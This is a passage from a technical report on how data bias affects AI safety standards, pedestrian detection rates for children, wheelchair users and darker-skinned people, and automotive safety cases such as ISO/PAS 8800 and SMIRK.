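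Criterion (c) is that the test data are large and diverse enough to cover the system's possible states after training. Here TR 5469 refers readers to TR 24027 for ways to keep unwanted bias out of the data. The amount of data needed depends partly on how reliable the safety function must be. Suppose the robot may miss at most one worker in 1,000. A test without a single miss supports that claim with 95% confidence only if it includes about 3,000 independent trials. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the workforce and the test copies that proportion, the test would need about 300,000 trials to include 3,000 with wheelchair users. Testing wheelchair users separately would take far fewer trials. But 3,000 recordings of one person in one chair would not be independent, so engineers also need many different people and chairs.

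Criterion (d) is that results remain stable across variations that a human would regard as the same case. Testers might turn the wheelchair a few degrees or put a box on the user's lap. One technique is metamorphic testing, in which they change an input in a way that should not alter the correct answer and check whether the output changes. Stable results can still be wrong, since a network that misses every wheelchair user gives perfectly stable results. People also decide which variations count as the same case, so the human cognitive biases listed in TR 24027 can affect the criterion.

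A developer could meet all four criteria with a robot that fails to detect wheelchair users more often than other workers, because none of the criteria limits the difference between groups. Engineers can address this in the HARA by entering a collision with a wheelchair user as a separate risk with its own target. They then have to find enough varied data for that risk and test it separately.

Annex C contains more detailed measures, taken mainly from a guideline by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The measures become stricter as the safety requirements rise. At the lowest level, developers examine where their test data come from, draw unbiased samples and record what they did to prevent bias. At the middle level, they also estimate how often each case occurs, compare the data with that estimate and look for bias within each case.

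Two of these measures could work against a small group. Developers may loosen the coverage standard for a case with scarce data if they check that case individually when they test the integrated system. Data are often scarcest for minorities, so the exception would apply where bias is most likely, and catching that bias would depend heavily on the later test. Matching the expected distribution also keeps rare groups rare in the data. In clause 10.2.5, ISO/IEC gives nearly the opposite advice for rare events with severe consequences, which is to include them in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This seems the better rule for a protective stop, although engineers must then correct for the altered proportions when they estimate the overall failure rate.

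### How bias weakens the properties

Annex B applies the three stages to the warehouse robot and to a car that uses cameras to perceive its surroundings. It lists the properties that the AI in each example needs. Bias is not on the list, but it can weaken every property that is. The properties in this table come from Annex B, while the links to bias and the tests are this report's own analysis. A miss means the robot fails to stop for a worker.

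| Property | How bias can weaken it | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability: engineers can state what the data and outputs should be | The data specification describes only standing workers | Compare the specification with a survey of everyone who enters the site, and ask wheelchair users to review it |
| Generalization: the network copes with cases between its training examples | It has too few examples of one group to learn from | Measure each group's miss rate with people and wheelchairs that are not in the training data |
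| Domain shift: the network still works if conditions differ from training | A new site employs people who were rare in the training data | Repeat the group tests with recordings from the new site |
| Robustness: small disturbances do not change the result | One group is already close to the limit of detection | Add increasing blur, glare and noise, and compare how fast each group's miss rate rises |
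| Diversity: redundant networks fail in different cases | All the networks learned from data with the same gap | Count how often every network misses the same person, by group |
| Confidence: the network's stated certainty is reliable | It is as certain about unfamiliar people as about familiar ones | For outputs with 99% stated confidence, compare the share that are correct in each group |
| Interpretability: engineers can find out what a result depends on | The network relies on a cue, such as moving legs, that some people lack | Hide the cue in test images and see whether detection fails |
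| Verifiability: engineers can assess performance and know when to stop testing | The overall result looks precise long before the result for a small group does | Require a sufficiently narrow margin of error for each group before testing ends |

Some ordinary quality checks need adjusting for the same reason. In the car example, two people label each image independently and a third relabels a random 10%. If 10,000 images include 100 wheelchair users, the third person will see only about ten of them. Sampling each group separately would show whether the labels are worse for some groups.

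### Controls and their side effects

IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design first, protective devices second, and information for users last. A robot too light and slow to injure anyone would be equally safe for all workers, whatever its network failed to detect. But TR 5469 covers only protective devices. Clause 10 describes ways to control and mitigate failures of these devices. It doesn't mention bias, though several of the methods would affect a biased network.

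One safeguard is redundancy. Suppose a robot has two networks and stops if either detects a worker. If each network misses 9.2% of wheelchair users and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only 0.85% of the time. If they learned from the same images and miss the same people, the figure stays at 9.2%. ISO/IEC therefore recommends diversity among the networks, such as different development teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. A second set of training data helps only if it includes the people missing from the first, and a different type of sensor may help more.

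Engineers can also add a monitor that stops the robot whenever an input looks unlike the training data. If the training data contains few wheelchairs, the monitor might stop the robot for every wheelchair user, even when it would drive safely past anyone else. Nobody would get hurt, so the bias would no longer be a hazard in the IEC 61508 sense. But it would still be unfair, and managers might react to the repeated stops by keeping wheelchair users out of the aisle.

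Pruning, which simplifies a network by removing parts that contribute little, could make a bias worse. In one method ISO/IEC describes, developers remove the neurons with low activation on ordinary inputs and then retest. If wheelchairs are rare in those inputs, neurons that respond mainly to wheelchairs may be among the first removed. A retest that reports only average performance might not reveal the loss.

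In Clause 11, ISO/IEC recommends process failure modes and effects analysis (PFMEA) for finding and eliminating sources of bias in training. Engineers write down how each step of the process could fail, what would follow, and how to prevent or detect the failure. One step might be recruiting people for the recordings. This step fails if every recruit can walk, because the network may then misjudge the distance to seated people. A recruitment quota could prevent this. Engineers can use the analysis to find a cause of bias before they have any test results.

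### Human supervisors

Some systems rely on a person to approve decisions or step in when something goes wrong. ISO/IEC warns in clause 8.2 that this human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can introduce new risks. In its example, an automated car drives cautiously because of black ice, and the driver, unaware of the ice, does not understand why and takes control.

This driver trusts the system too little. Clause 8.2 does not discuss the opposite error, automation bias. A warehouse supervisor who watches the robot by video could make either error. The supervisor might override a correct stop because a pallet hides the wheelchair user from the camera, or see someone in the robot's path and assume the robot has detected them. A later section covers experiments that measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice.

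ISO/IEC TR 5469 also suggests giving the supervisor a decision aid, such as a simulation of what would happen after each possible choice, and assigns the aid to usage level C or D. Level D is hard to justify because it is meant for AI that cannot affect the safety function, and a supervisor who habitually follows the simulation will pass on its errors. If those errors are more common for one group, the human check will be biased too.

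### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin objects to how TR 5469 describes AI systems in general. In the wording that Ladkin quotes, a model holds the knowledge and an algorithm uses it to produce, for example, a prediction. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, so existing standards can usually deal with it. Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network adjusted the commands of a conventional controller, so that the pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The controller issued commands instead of predictions, it contained the AI, and wrong commands could cause harm. Ladkin concludes that the description in TR 5469 does not fit such systems, and adds that the report's list of definitions omits "model" and "algorithm".

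Some of this criticism probably concerns a draft. In the published clause 8.1.2, ISO/IEC describes a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, and says that parameters learned from data can be too complex to verify with existing methods. The report also defines "AI model". This version fits a neural controller better, and Ladkin concedes that a prediction was only one example of an output. But Ladkin's conclusion still holds for controllers that keep learning during flight, because ISO/IEC assumes in its classification table that learning has ended before use at levels A1 to C.

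Ladkin's proposal for judging safety bears on bias, although the paper does not discuss bias itself. Under the proposal, engineers should identify which queries the rest of the system will send to a model and argue that the model is accurate on those. An adaptive controller should be accurate on all inputs in its operating range. By that standard, good average accuracy is not enough for the warehouse robot, because the distance to a wheelchair user is one of the things it has to estimate.

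Ladkin also separates precise questions, which have definite answers, from vague ones. Annex A contains a good example. ISO/IEC observes there that "detect all pedestrians" is hard to specify because engineers would have to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. Existing standards for protective sensors instead define person detection through measurements, such as whether a certain number of pixels return a value within a tolerance. Engineers then don't have to list every kind of person, but they still need to check that the tolerance works for people of different shapes and heights.

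### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

SC 42 is developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing general safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industry to adopt. ISO/IEC originally planned a single document but then split it, registering Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, lists Part 1 as requirements, Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 as examples of application. The specification covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, and developers are to use it alongside the functional safety standards for their own field. BSI notes that it also covers how security threats can affect safety.

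The specification was still a draft in mid-2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April. In June, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, listed 22440 as a draft and mentioned an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

DIN's summaries of the three parts do not mention bias. If Part 1 turns the four data criteria into requirements, a manufacturer that claims to follow it will have to show which scenarios its test data cover. Wheelchair users will benefit only if the manufacturer's hazard analysis includes them.

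## Pedestrian detectors that miss some people more often

The miss rates for prams and wheelchairs in the earlier sections are invented, but researchers have run the same kind of test on real detectors. They take street photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each pedestrian, add a label such as "child" or "adult" to each box, and compare the detectors' miss rates across labels. In the largest such comparison by age, every detector missed children more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker, and there seems to be no published miss rate for wheelchair users.

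### Skin tone and the placing of boxes

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) divided pedestrians in BDD100K, a public collection of American driving images, into lighter- and darker-skinned groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns. They kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels, because below that size even a single annotator labelled the same person inconsistently. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test set.

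The team tested eight versions of two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. It scored them by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more real people and falls when it reports people who are not there. A detection counts only if the detector's box overlaps the annotator's box enough. When the overlap had to be at least 75%, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When 50% was enough, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%.

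The detectors therefore found both groups about equally often, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. If the predicted and true boxes are the same size, a predicted box can be off sideways by up to a third of its width and still count as a detection under the 50% rule, but only by up to a seventh under the 75% rule. An inaccurate box is less serious than a miss, though it could matter in a car that estimates distance from where the bottom of the box meets the road.

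Wilson and colleagues tested possible explanations for the gap. It grew slightly when they removed partly hidden people from the test. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the gap persisted in daylight and reversed at night, but only 15 darker-skinned people appeared at night. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so errors on lighter-skinned people had more influence on training. When the researchers gave errors on darker-skinned people three times the weight, the strict score rose for both groups and the gap narrowed from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

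The team estimated that the score for the darker-skinned group could be wrong by 17 points, which is more than the gap between the groups. All eight detectors showed the gap, but they were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is little evidence of a gap among other people.

### A finding that disappeared

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of eight detectors on 8,311 images from three public collections. Four of the detectors were built for objects in general and four for pedestrians. Two annotators judged age and sex by appearance, producing 20,115 age labels and 16,070 sex labels. The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from Wilson's team, which had collected them for the BDD100K training images.

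The latest version of the paper, from October 2024, has a different title, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, and a different result for skin tone.

| Average gap in miss rate (percentage points) | First version, 2023 | Latest version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Between children and adults | 19.67 | 20.14 |
| Between women and men | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Between dark and light skin | 7.52 | 0.44, not significant |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced almost all of the original skin-tone gap. Across the other six, the gap averaged only about a quarter of a percentage point. In the first version, YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 306 of 789 dark-skinned people (38.78%), which would be an odd coincidence for two different networks. In the latest version, they miss between 2% and 6% of dark-skinned people at every level of image contrast. The most likely explanation is a processing error in the first version.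 The researchers have since replaced that version's result, so citations of the 7.52-point gap or the original title are out of date.

The age gap remained after the revision, with detectors missing on average about 44% of children and 24% of adults. The most accurate detectors had the largest relative gap. Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, whereas PRNet missed about 44% and 61%. A manufacturer that chose Faster R-CNN over PRNet for its low overall miss rate would protect children better, but the detector would still miss children about five times as often as adults.

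### Why detectors miss children

Children appear smaller in images than adults at the same distance. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a 1.2 m child at 20 m looks as tall as a 1.8 m adult at 30 m. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same size, so their test cannot show whether detectors miss children for any reason other than their size.

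That comparison would help an engineer choose a remedy, such as a higher-resolution camera, but the gap would be no less dangerous, because a child in front of a car is smaller than an adult in the same place. For a safety assessment, it is fairer to compare children and adults at equal distances, which a collection of street photographs doesn't allow.

Children are also rare in the data, making up only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, or 3%. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as 20% of the adults and found nearly the same gap, so the imbalance in the test images did not create it. This does not rule out an effect from imbalance in the training images, because the researchers used the same trained networks each time. Measuring that effect would require retraining a detector with more children.

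Darkness makes detection worse for everyone and widens some gaps. In the first version of the study, women's miss rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than men's at night, but the two rates were almost identical by day. The latest version also reports smaller gaps for age, sex and skin tone by day than at night. Contrast explains little of the gap between children and adults, which stayed between 18 and 21 points at all three contrast levels.

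Four pedestrian detectors had about the same average age gap in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three of the four no longer showed a statistically significant age gap in rainy images, but this may reflect a small sample. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with only 20 children, and with so few, a large gap can easily fail a significance test.

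Occlusion, where something hides part of a person, probably also affects children more, since a parked car that covers an adult's legs may cover a child's chest. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of occlusion on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They tested eight detectors, including three versions of the more recent YOLOv12. On average, the miss rate was about 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for part of the face or an ear.

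The detectors also missed people with straight, parallel legs 6.8 points more often than people in mid-stride. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, although drivers usually have a side view of people crossing the road. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people taller than 110 pixels and found similar gaps in the same direction, so small bounding boxes do not explain them. They did not label anyone's age or report results by lighting, so their study cannot show why detectors miss children, even though it has the better control for size.

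Labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true miss rates are 44% for children and 24% for adults, and annotators mistake 1% of the adults for children. In Li's data, that would add about 195 adults to the 591 children, and the measured miss rate for "children" would fall to 39%. Also, if an annotator overlooks a child in a dark doorway and draws no box, the measured miss rate won't include a detector's failure to find that child.

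### Wheelchair users

Li and colleagues left disability out because annotators cannot judge it consistently in images from a car's camera. Wheelchairs are easier to see than many disabilities, but they do not all look alike. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) makes this point with 467 photographs for testing how well models recognise different configurations. The photographs are meant to help automated vehicles take wheelchair users on board and secure their chairs. They could help researchers choose which types of wheelchair to include in a road test, but they do not measure how often detectors miss wheelchair users in traffic.

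Some researchers want general-purpose language models to make the driving decisions that follow detection. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on written descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers added a phrase about the pedestrian, such as "wheelchair user" or "blind", and asked each model whether the car should stop. All four stopped less often for a pedestrian described as paralysed. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 10% of those scenes, compared with about 70% for its median pedestrian group.

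The paralysis result may partly reflect a contradiction in the text, since a model could infer that a paralysed person will not step into the road. That doesn't explain why Qwen-3 also stopped less often for women than for men. The experiment shows that equal detection rates would not guarantee equal treatment, although these models were not driving cars.

### From a missed detection to an injury

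A detector examines each image separately, but a car captures many images of the same person. Tracking software links the detections and can bridge a gap of a few frames. If a detector missed 44% of children and 24% of adults in each frame, and its errors were independent, it would miss 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults in five frames running. Both risks fall steeply, but the ratio between them rises from about 2 to about 20. In practice the errors are not independent, because a child who is small and badly lit in one frame will usually be so in the next. Five frames therefore help less than in this calculation.

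Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can compensate for the camera. They send out their own signals, so they do not need daylight, and neither depends much on skin tone. But a small body returns a weaker radar echo and fewer laser points than a large one, so these sensors may narrow the gap for children without closing it.

For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring association AAA tested whether four production cars travelling at 40 km/h could stop in time for an adult dummy crossing the road. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs. In 2019, earlier versions of the same models had hit it in all 16. AAA then repeated the 2025 night runs with the dummy in the reflective clothing that road workers wear.

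| Car | Night runs without a collision, ordinary clothing | Night runs without a collision, reflective clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Reflective clothing slightly improved the total, from 12 to 13, while the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five runs. Five runs per car is a small sample, but this may be a bias against road workers in a finished product that doesn't show in the average.

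The Malibu's results show that a fraction of a second can decide whether a car stops in time. In its one successful night run with ordinary clothing, it began braking 8.9 m from the dummy and stopped 1.2 m short. In two other runs it began braking at 7.0 m and hit the dummy at 11 and 21 km/h. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers the 1.9 m difference in 0.17 seconds, about five frames for a camera recording 30 images a second. But early detection doesn't guarantee a stop. In a fourth run the Malibu began braking at 8.8 m, braked less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h.

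AAA did not use a child dummy, but a car could detect a child later than an adult because a child looks smaller at the same distance. If detection depends only on height in the image, a car that first detects a 1.8 m adult at 12 m on a dark road will first detect a 1.2 m child at 8 m. If tracking then takes a tenth of a second, the car starts to brake 10.9 m from the adult and 6.9 m from the child. The Malibu's runs suggest that, at those distances, it would stop for the adult and hit the child.

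A 20-point gap in a benchmark does not mean that cars will injure 20% more children. Benchmarks include people on the pavement and people too far away to be in danger, and they count a badly placed box as a miss. Their results also depend on how confident a detector must be before a detection counts. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised that threshold from 0 to 0.75, the overall miss rate of a small YOLOv12 model rose from 6% to 62%. An injury rate would also depend on how often children are near the cars, how fast the cars travel there and how the rest of the system reacts.

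Production systems are likely to matter more as they become more common. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has adopted a standard that requires pedestrian emergency braking on cars and other light vehicles. How much the standard helps children will depend on how well each system responds to small pedestrians.

### Cruise and the detection of children

In October 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after incidents in which its cars came too close to pedestrians. The investigation covered 594 vehicles and pedestrians of all ages, as Laing and Welch (2023) reported in *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians*. In its first report, the regulator described the total number of relevant incidents as unknown, according to 404 Media.

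The next month The Intercept published details from Cruise's internal safety documents, which treated children as a special category because they move unpredictably. One document, quoted in InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*, warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children" and might need to distinguish them from adults to do so. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* describes another assessment, based on simulations, that could not rule out that a driverless car "might have struck the child". In a test drive described in The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph.

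Cruise rejected the main accusation, and a spokesperson said the report misrepresented the company's practices. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said it was "inaccurate" to say that its cars were not detecting children or taking appropriate care around them. Cruise did admit that an error had made cars lose track of children, and said it had fixed the problem. According to Futurism, an internal memo shows that the company ran fewer cars during the day, when more children are about.

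The documents describe several different faults. Failing to recognise a child is a miss in the benchmark sense, and losing track of one is a tracking failure. The car that hit the dummy had detected it, so the fault lay in a later step. A car that detects a child but predicts that the child will walk as steadily as an adult has a prediction fault, which equal miss rates for children and adults would not fix. These accounts show that Cruise knew of a hazard, but they do not show how large it was, because none gives a miss rate or an injury rate for children.

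### Fewer injuries overall, more for one group

Suppose a fleet with such a fault still injured fewer people than human drivers do. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that engineers call this a positive risk balance, meaning that the automated vehicle presents no more risk than a human-driven one. The criterion resembles GAMAB, the rule in TR 5469 that compares a new system's total risk with the old one's. Here are invented injury figures for two fleets that cover the same distance on the same streets as human drivers.

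| Pedestrians injured | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Children | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 49 |

Both fleets have a positive risk balance. But Fleet A injures 40% more children than human drivers do, in effect moving risk from adults to children. Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept a positive risk balance as one criterion, but they also require developers to limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving and follow industry safety standards. In slides from the same year, Koopman (2024) gives a stricter rule about transfer, which is that developers should avoid increasing any group's risk and make an extra effort to reduce it for vulnerable groups.

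The case for allowing Fleet A is that a ban would spare four children but injure 50 more adults, which is hard to justify if every injury counts equally. Defenders of the stricter rule can answer that children gain nothing from the adults' safety and did not agree to be put at risk for it. Koopman also argues that a good statistical record does not excuse negligence, just as a history of careful driving does not excuse running a red light. On this view, a company that knows its cars endanger children cannot justify those injuries by pointing to the adults it has spared.

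A company usually has options besides launching Fleet A unchanged or keeping it off the road. It could keep the cars away from schools, slow them down wherever a child might appear, or wait for a better detector. If such measures bring the number of injured children below ten and preserve most of the benefit to adults, the company no longer faces the dilemma. The stricter rule therefore seems right as a default, though it is harder to defend where every remedy has failed and the benefit to everyone else is large.

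One difficulty with the rule is choosing the groups. Anyone who divides the population finely enough will find some group whose risk has gone up. If an analyst compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will appear to have changed even when none has. Developers therefore need to name the groups before they see the data, and should have reasons for choosing them, such as children's small size or the clothing road workers have to wear.

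Human driving is also an imperfect baseline. Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than white pedestrians for a driver to yield. A fleet that copied this behaviour would not increase any group's risk. Fleet B raises a similar problem. It reduces injuries by 56% for adults but only 10% for children, without transferring risk from one group to the other. A detection gap alone therefore does not prove that a fleet has broken the stricter rule, though Koopman's call for extra effort to protect vulnerable groups still applies to Fleet B.

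Crash statistics are a slow way to find out whether a company has launched Fleet A or Fleet B, because children are a small share of injured pedestrians. Evidence before launch has to come from separate detection and braking tests for each group, and from a safety argument that connects their results to injuries on the road.

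## ISO/PAS 8800 and the safety case for a pedestrian braking system

Carmakers can draw on three ISO documents for that safety argument. ISO 26262 deals with parts that malfunction, and ISO 21448 with parts that work as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both to AI. Engineers who follow it examine their training data for gaps, but an earlier hazard analysis largely determines which groups of people they check for.

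### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508. Engineers who apply it list hazardous events and rate each for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily someone could still prevent harm). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development. Events below A need only ordinary quality management.

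A malfunction is a departure from specified behaviour, so a system that fails to do something nobody specified has not malfunctioned. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), which describes BMW's approach, uses potholes as an example. If the definition of an automated driving function does not mention bad road surfaces, engineers applying ISO 26262 will not derive a safety requirement for them. Similarly, if the definition of a braking system covered only people who stand or walk, engineers would not derive a safety requirement for wheelchair users.

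ISO 21448 addresses "safety of the intended functionality", which covers cases where a camera and model have no fault but still miss a child at dusk. Engineers look for insufficiencies, which are limits of performance or gaps in the specification, and for the triggering conditions that expose them.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat rare situations differently, which matters for small groups. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) rated the risk of a hands-off driving feature switching on by mistake on the wrong kind of road. Under ISO 26262, moderate severity, low exposure and moderate controllability put the event below ASIL A. ISO 21448 disregards exposure at this step, so the same event required an assessment of the remaining risk.

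The exposure rating in ISO 26262 can also weaken the safety requirements for groups that cars rarely meet. An event with the worst ratings for severity and controllability drops from ASIL D to ASIL B if exposure falls from level 4 to level 2. Engineers who list "collision with a wheelchair user" separately, so that it gets its own tests, could therefore give it a lower ASIL than collisions with pedestrians in general. They should give it the same ASIL.

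ISO 21448 does not fully protect small groups either. Developers may accept the remaining risk under GAMAB or a positive risk balance, and both rules can compare total risk rather than the risk to each group.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document that ISO must convert or withdraw within six years. One standards catalogue listed PAS 8800 at stage 90.92, due for revision, in February 2026.

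Unlike TR 24027 and TR 5469, PAS 8800 contains requirements. ISO considered the uses of AI too varied, and thought the technology was changing too fast, for detailed rules about products or processes, so the specification concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for a particular project. It covers AI safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring after sale.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 covers ordinary software, even if it prepares the model's input. A team applying both standards could still miss some causes of bias. Suppose a program shrinks each camera image to save computing time and leaves a distant child only a few pixels tall. The program meets its specification, so engineers looking for malfunctions find nothing.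 If the model then misses the child, a team that examines only the model may blame the training data.

ISO leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level work under the other standards. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise states that engineers must formulate safety requirements before the AI lifecycle begins. Werling and colleagues object that this assumes too much for cars that drive without constant supervision, because existing standards do not explain how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for its AI. Bias can enter at this step if the AI team receives a single error rate for all pedestrians.

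### Where bias stands among the properties

The table of contents of PAS 8800 has no heading on bias or fairness, but the introduction lists TR 24027 as a possible source of guidance on aspects of AI that are relevant to safety-related properties. These properties are a subset of the general AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989, and PAS 8800 adapts the framework for them from TR 5469.

Abbaspour and colleagues do treat bias as a safety property. They derive requirements from three properties for a module that decides whether the car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed:

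- Robustness: accuracy falls by less than 1% with moderate camera noise or satellite positions that are off by up to 5 m.
- Reliability: at least 99% of decisions are correct by day and night.
- Bias and fairness: accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.

The third requirement concerns fairness between places, but engineers could use the same form of words for children and adults.

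PAS 8800 has a separate list of properties for datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Bias is not on the list, and a shortage of children in the data would count mainly as a lack of completeness or representativeness.

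Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A complete dataset covers the whole range of intended inputs, including the situations that matter most for safety. A representative dataset, in the usual sense, resembles what the car will meet, so it may contain hardly any examples of children in the dark. The advice in TR 5469 on rare events with severe consequences favours completeness.

Some dataset requirements can make the data less complete. One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues rejects pedestrian samples when more than 70% of the person is hidden. A car bonnet 0.9 m high hides half of a 1.8 m adult standing right behind it and three quarters of a 1.2 m child. The requirement would therefore keep the adult but exclude the child, although a child behind a parked car is among the cases a braking system most needs to handle.

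### From missing children to late braking

ISO includes a causal model in PAS 8800 to help engineers trace such problems. Burton (2022) proposed one in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* while ISO was still drafting the specification. In Burton's version, a cause creates an insufficiency in the machine-learning model, certain inputs trigger an error, and the error becomes a failure if nothing else in the system compensates. The table applies these terms to a shortage of children in the training data.

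| Link | In this example | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The training data contain few children | Dataset requirements and dataset safety analysis |
| Insufficiency | The model has not learned to recognise small pedestrians | A separate miss rate for children |
| Trigger | A child steps out between parked cars | Test scenarios with partly hidden children |
| Error | The model reports nobody in several successive images | Comparison with radar or lidar |
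| Failure | The car brakes late | Braking tests with a child dummy, and monitoring in the field |

The first safeguard is the requirement. Burton expresses a safety requirement as a guarantee that must hold whenever certain assumptions do, such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 m in time to stop". Since no model achieves this every time, engineers set an acceptance criterion, AC:

P(guarantee met | assumptions hold) ≥ AC.

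This probability is an average over all inputs, so it can hide a high failure rate for children. A second condition prevents this:

P(guarantee met | assumptions hold and the pedestrian is a child) ≥ AC.

Burton also says that a guarantee can require errors to be distributed equally across input classes. This requirement resembles the equality of opportunity measure in TR 24027, although Burton presents it as a matter of performance.

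The next safeguard is the dataset safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several methods, including a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which reviewers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a dataset. For children, these might lead to "no children at night", "fewer children than adults at close range" and "children with the wrong label". Fault tree analysis instead starts with a collision with a child and works back to its possible causes. Both methods can identify risks to children only if an analyst thinks to consider them.

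If this analysis doesn't find the gap, a test that measures the miss rate for children separately may still reveal it. For a false negative caused by poor generalisation, Burton recommends a more balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors while the car is driving. Engineers also need to measure the comparison's diagnostic coverage, the share of errors it catches, separately for children.

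Field monitoring is the last safeguard, and some common methods would probably miss this fault. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the distribution of inputs, falling confidence scores and inputs unlike the training data. But a gap present from the start causes no change, and an undetected child has no confidence score. Better evidence would come from cases where the radar tracked something the camera model missed, or where the driver braked hard before the system did. The manufacturer could then check whether a child was present, retrain the model and repeat the tests before releasing it.

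### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building such arguments called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the model, managing data, training, testing on unseen data, and putting the model into the larger system. Each stage ends with an argument, and the method calls for 34 documents, datasets and other artefacts. Engineers usually draw the arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links these to evidence.

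In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system. They used AMLAS to write it. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. Its operating conditions are a rural road in clear daylight, a maximum speed of 70 km/h and no more than one pedestrian.

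When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a version of the YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a person. A second network, which the developers call a safety cage, then checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it does, and the object passes some plausibility checks, the car brakes at full power.

The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It covers two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the team rated it highly controllable because the driver can brake. Braking for something that isn't a pedestrian can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The safety cage exists to prevent this "ghost braking".

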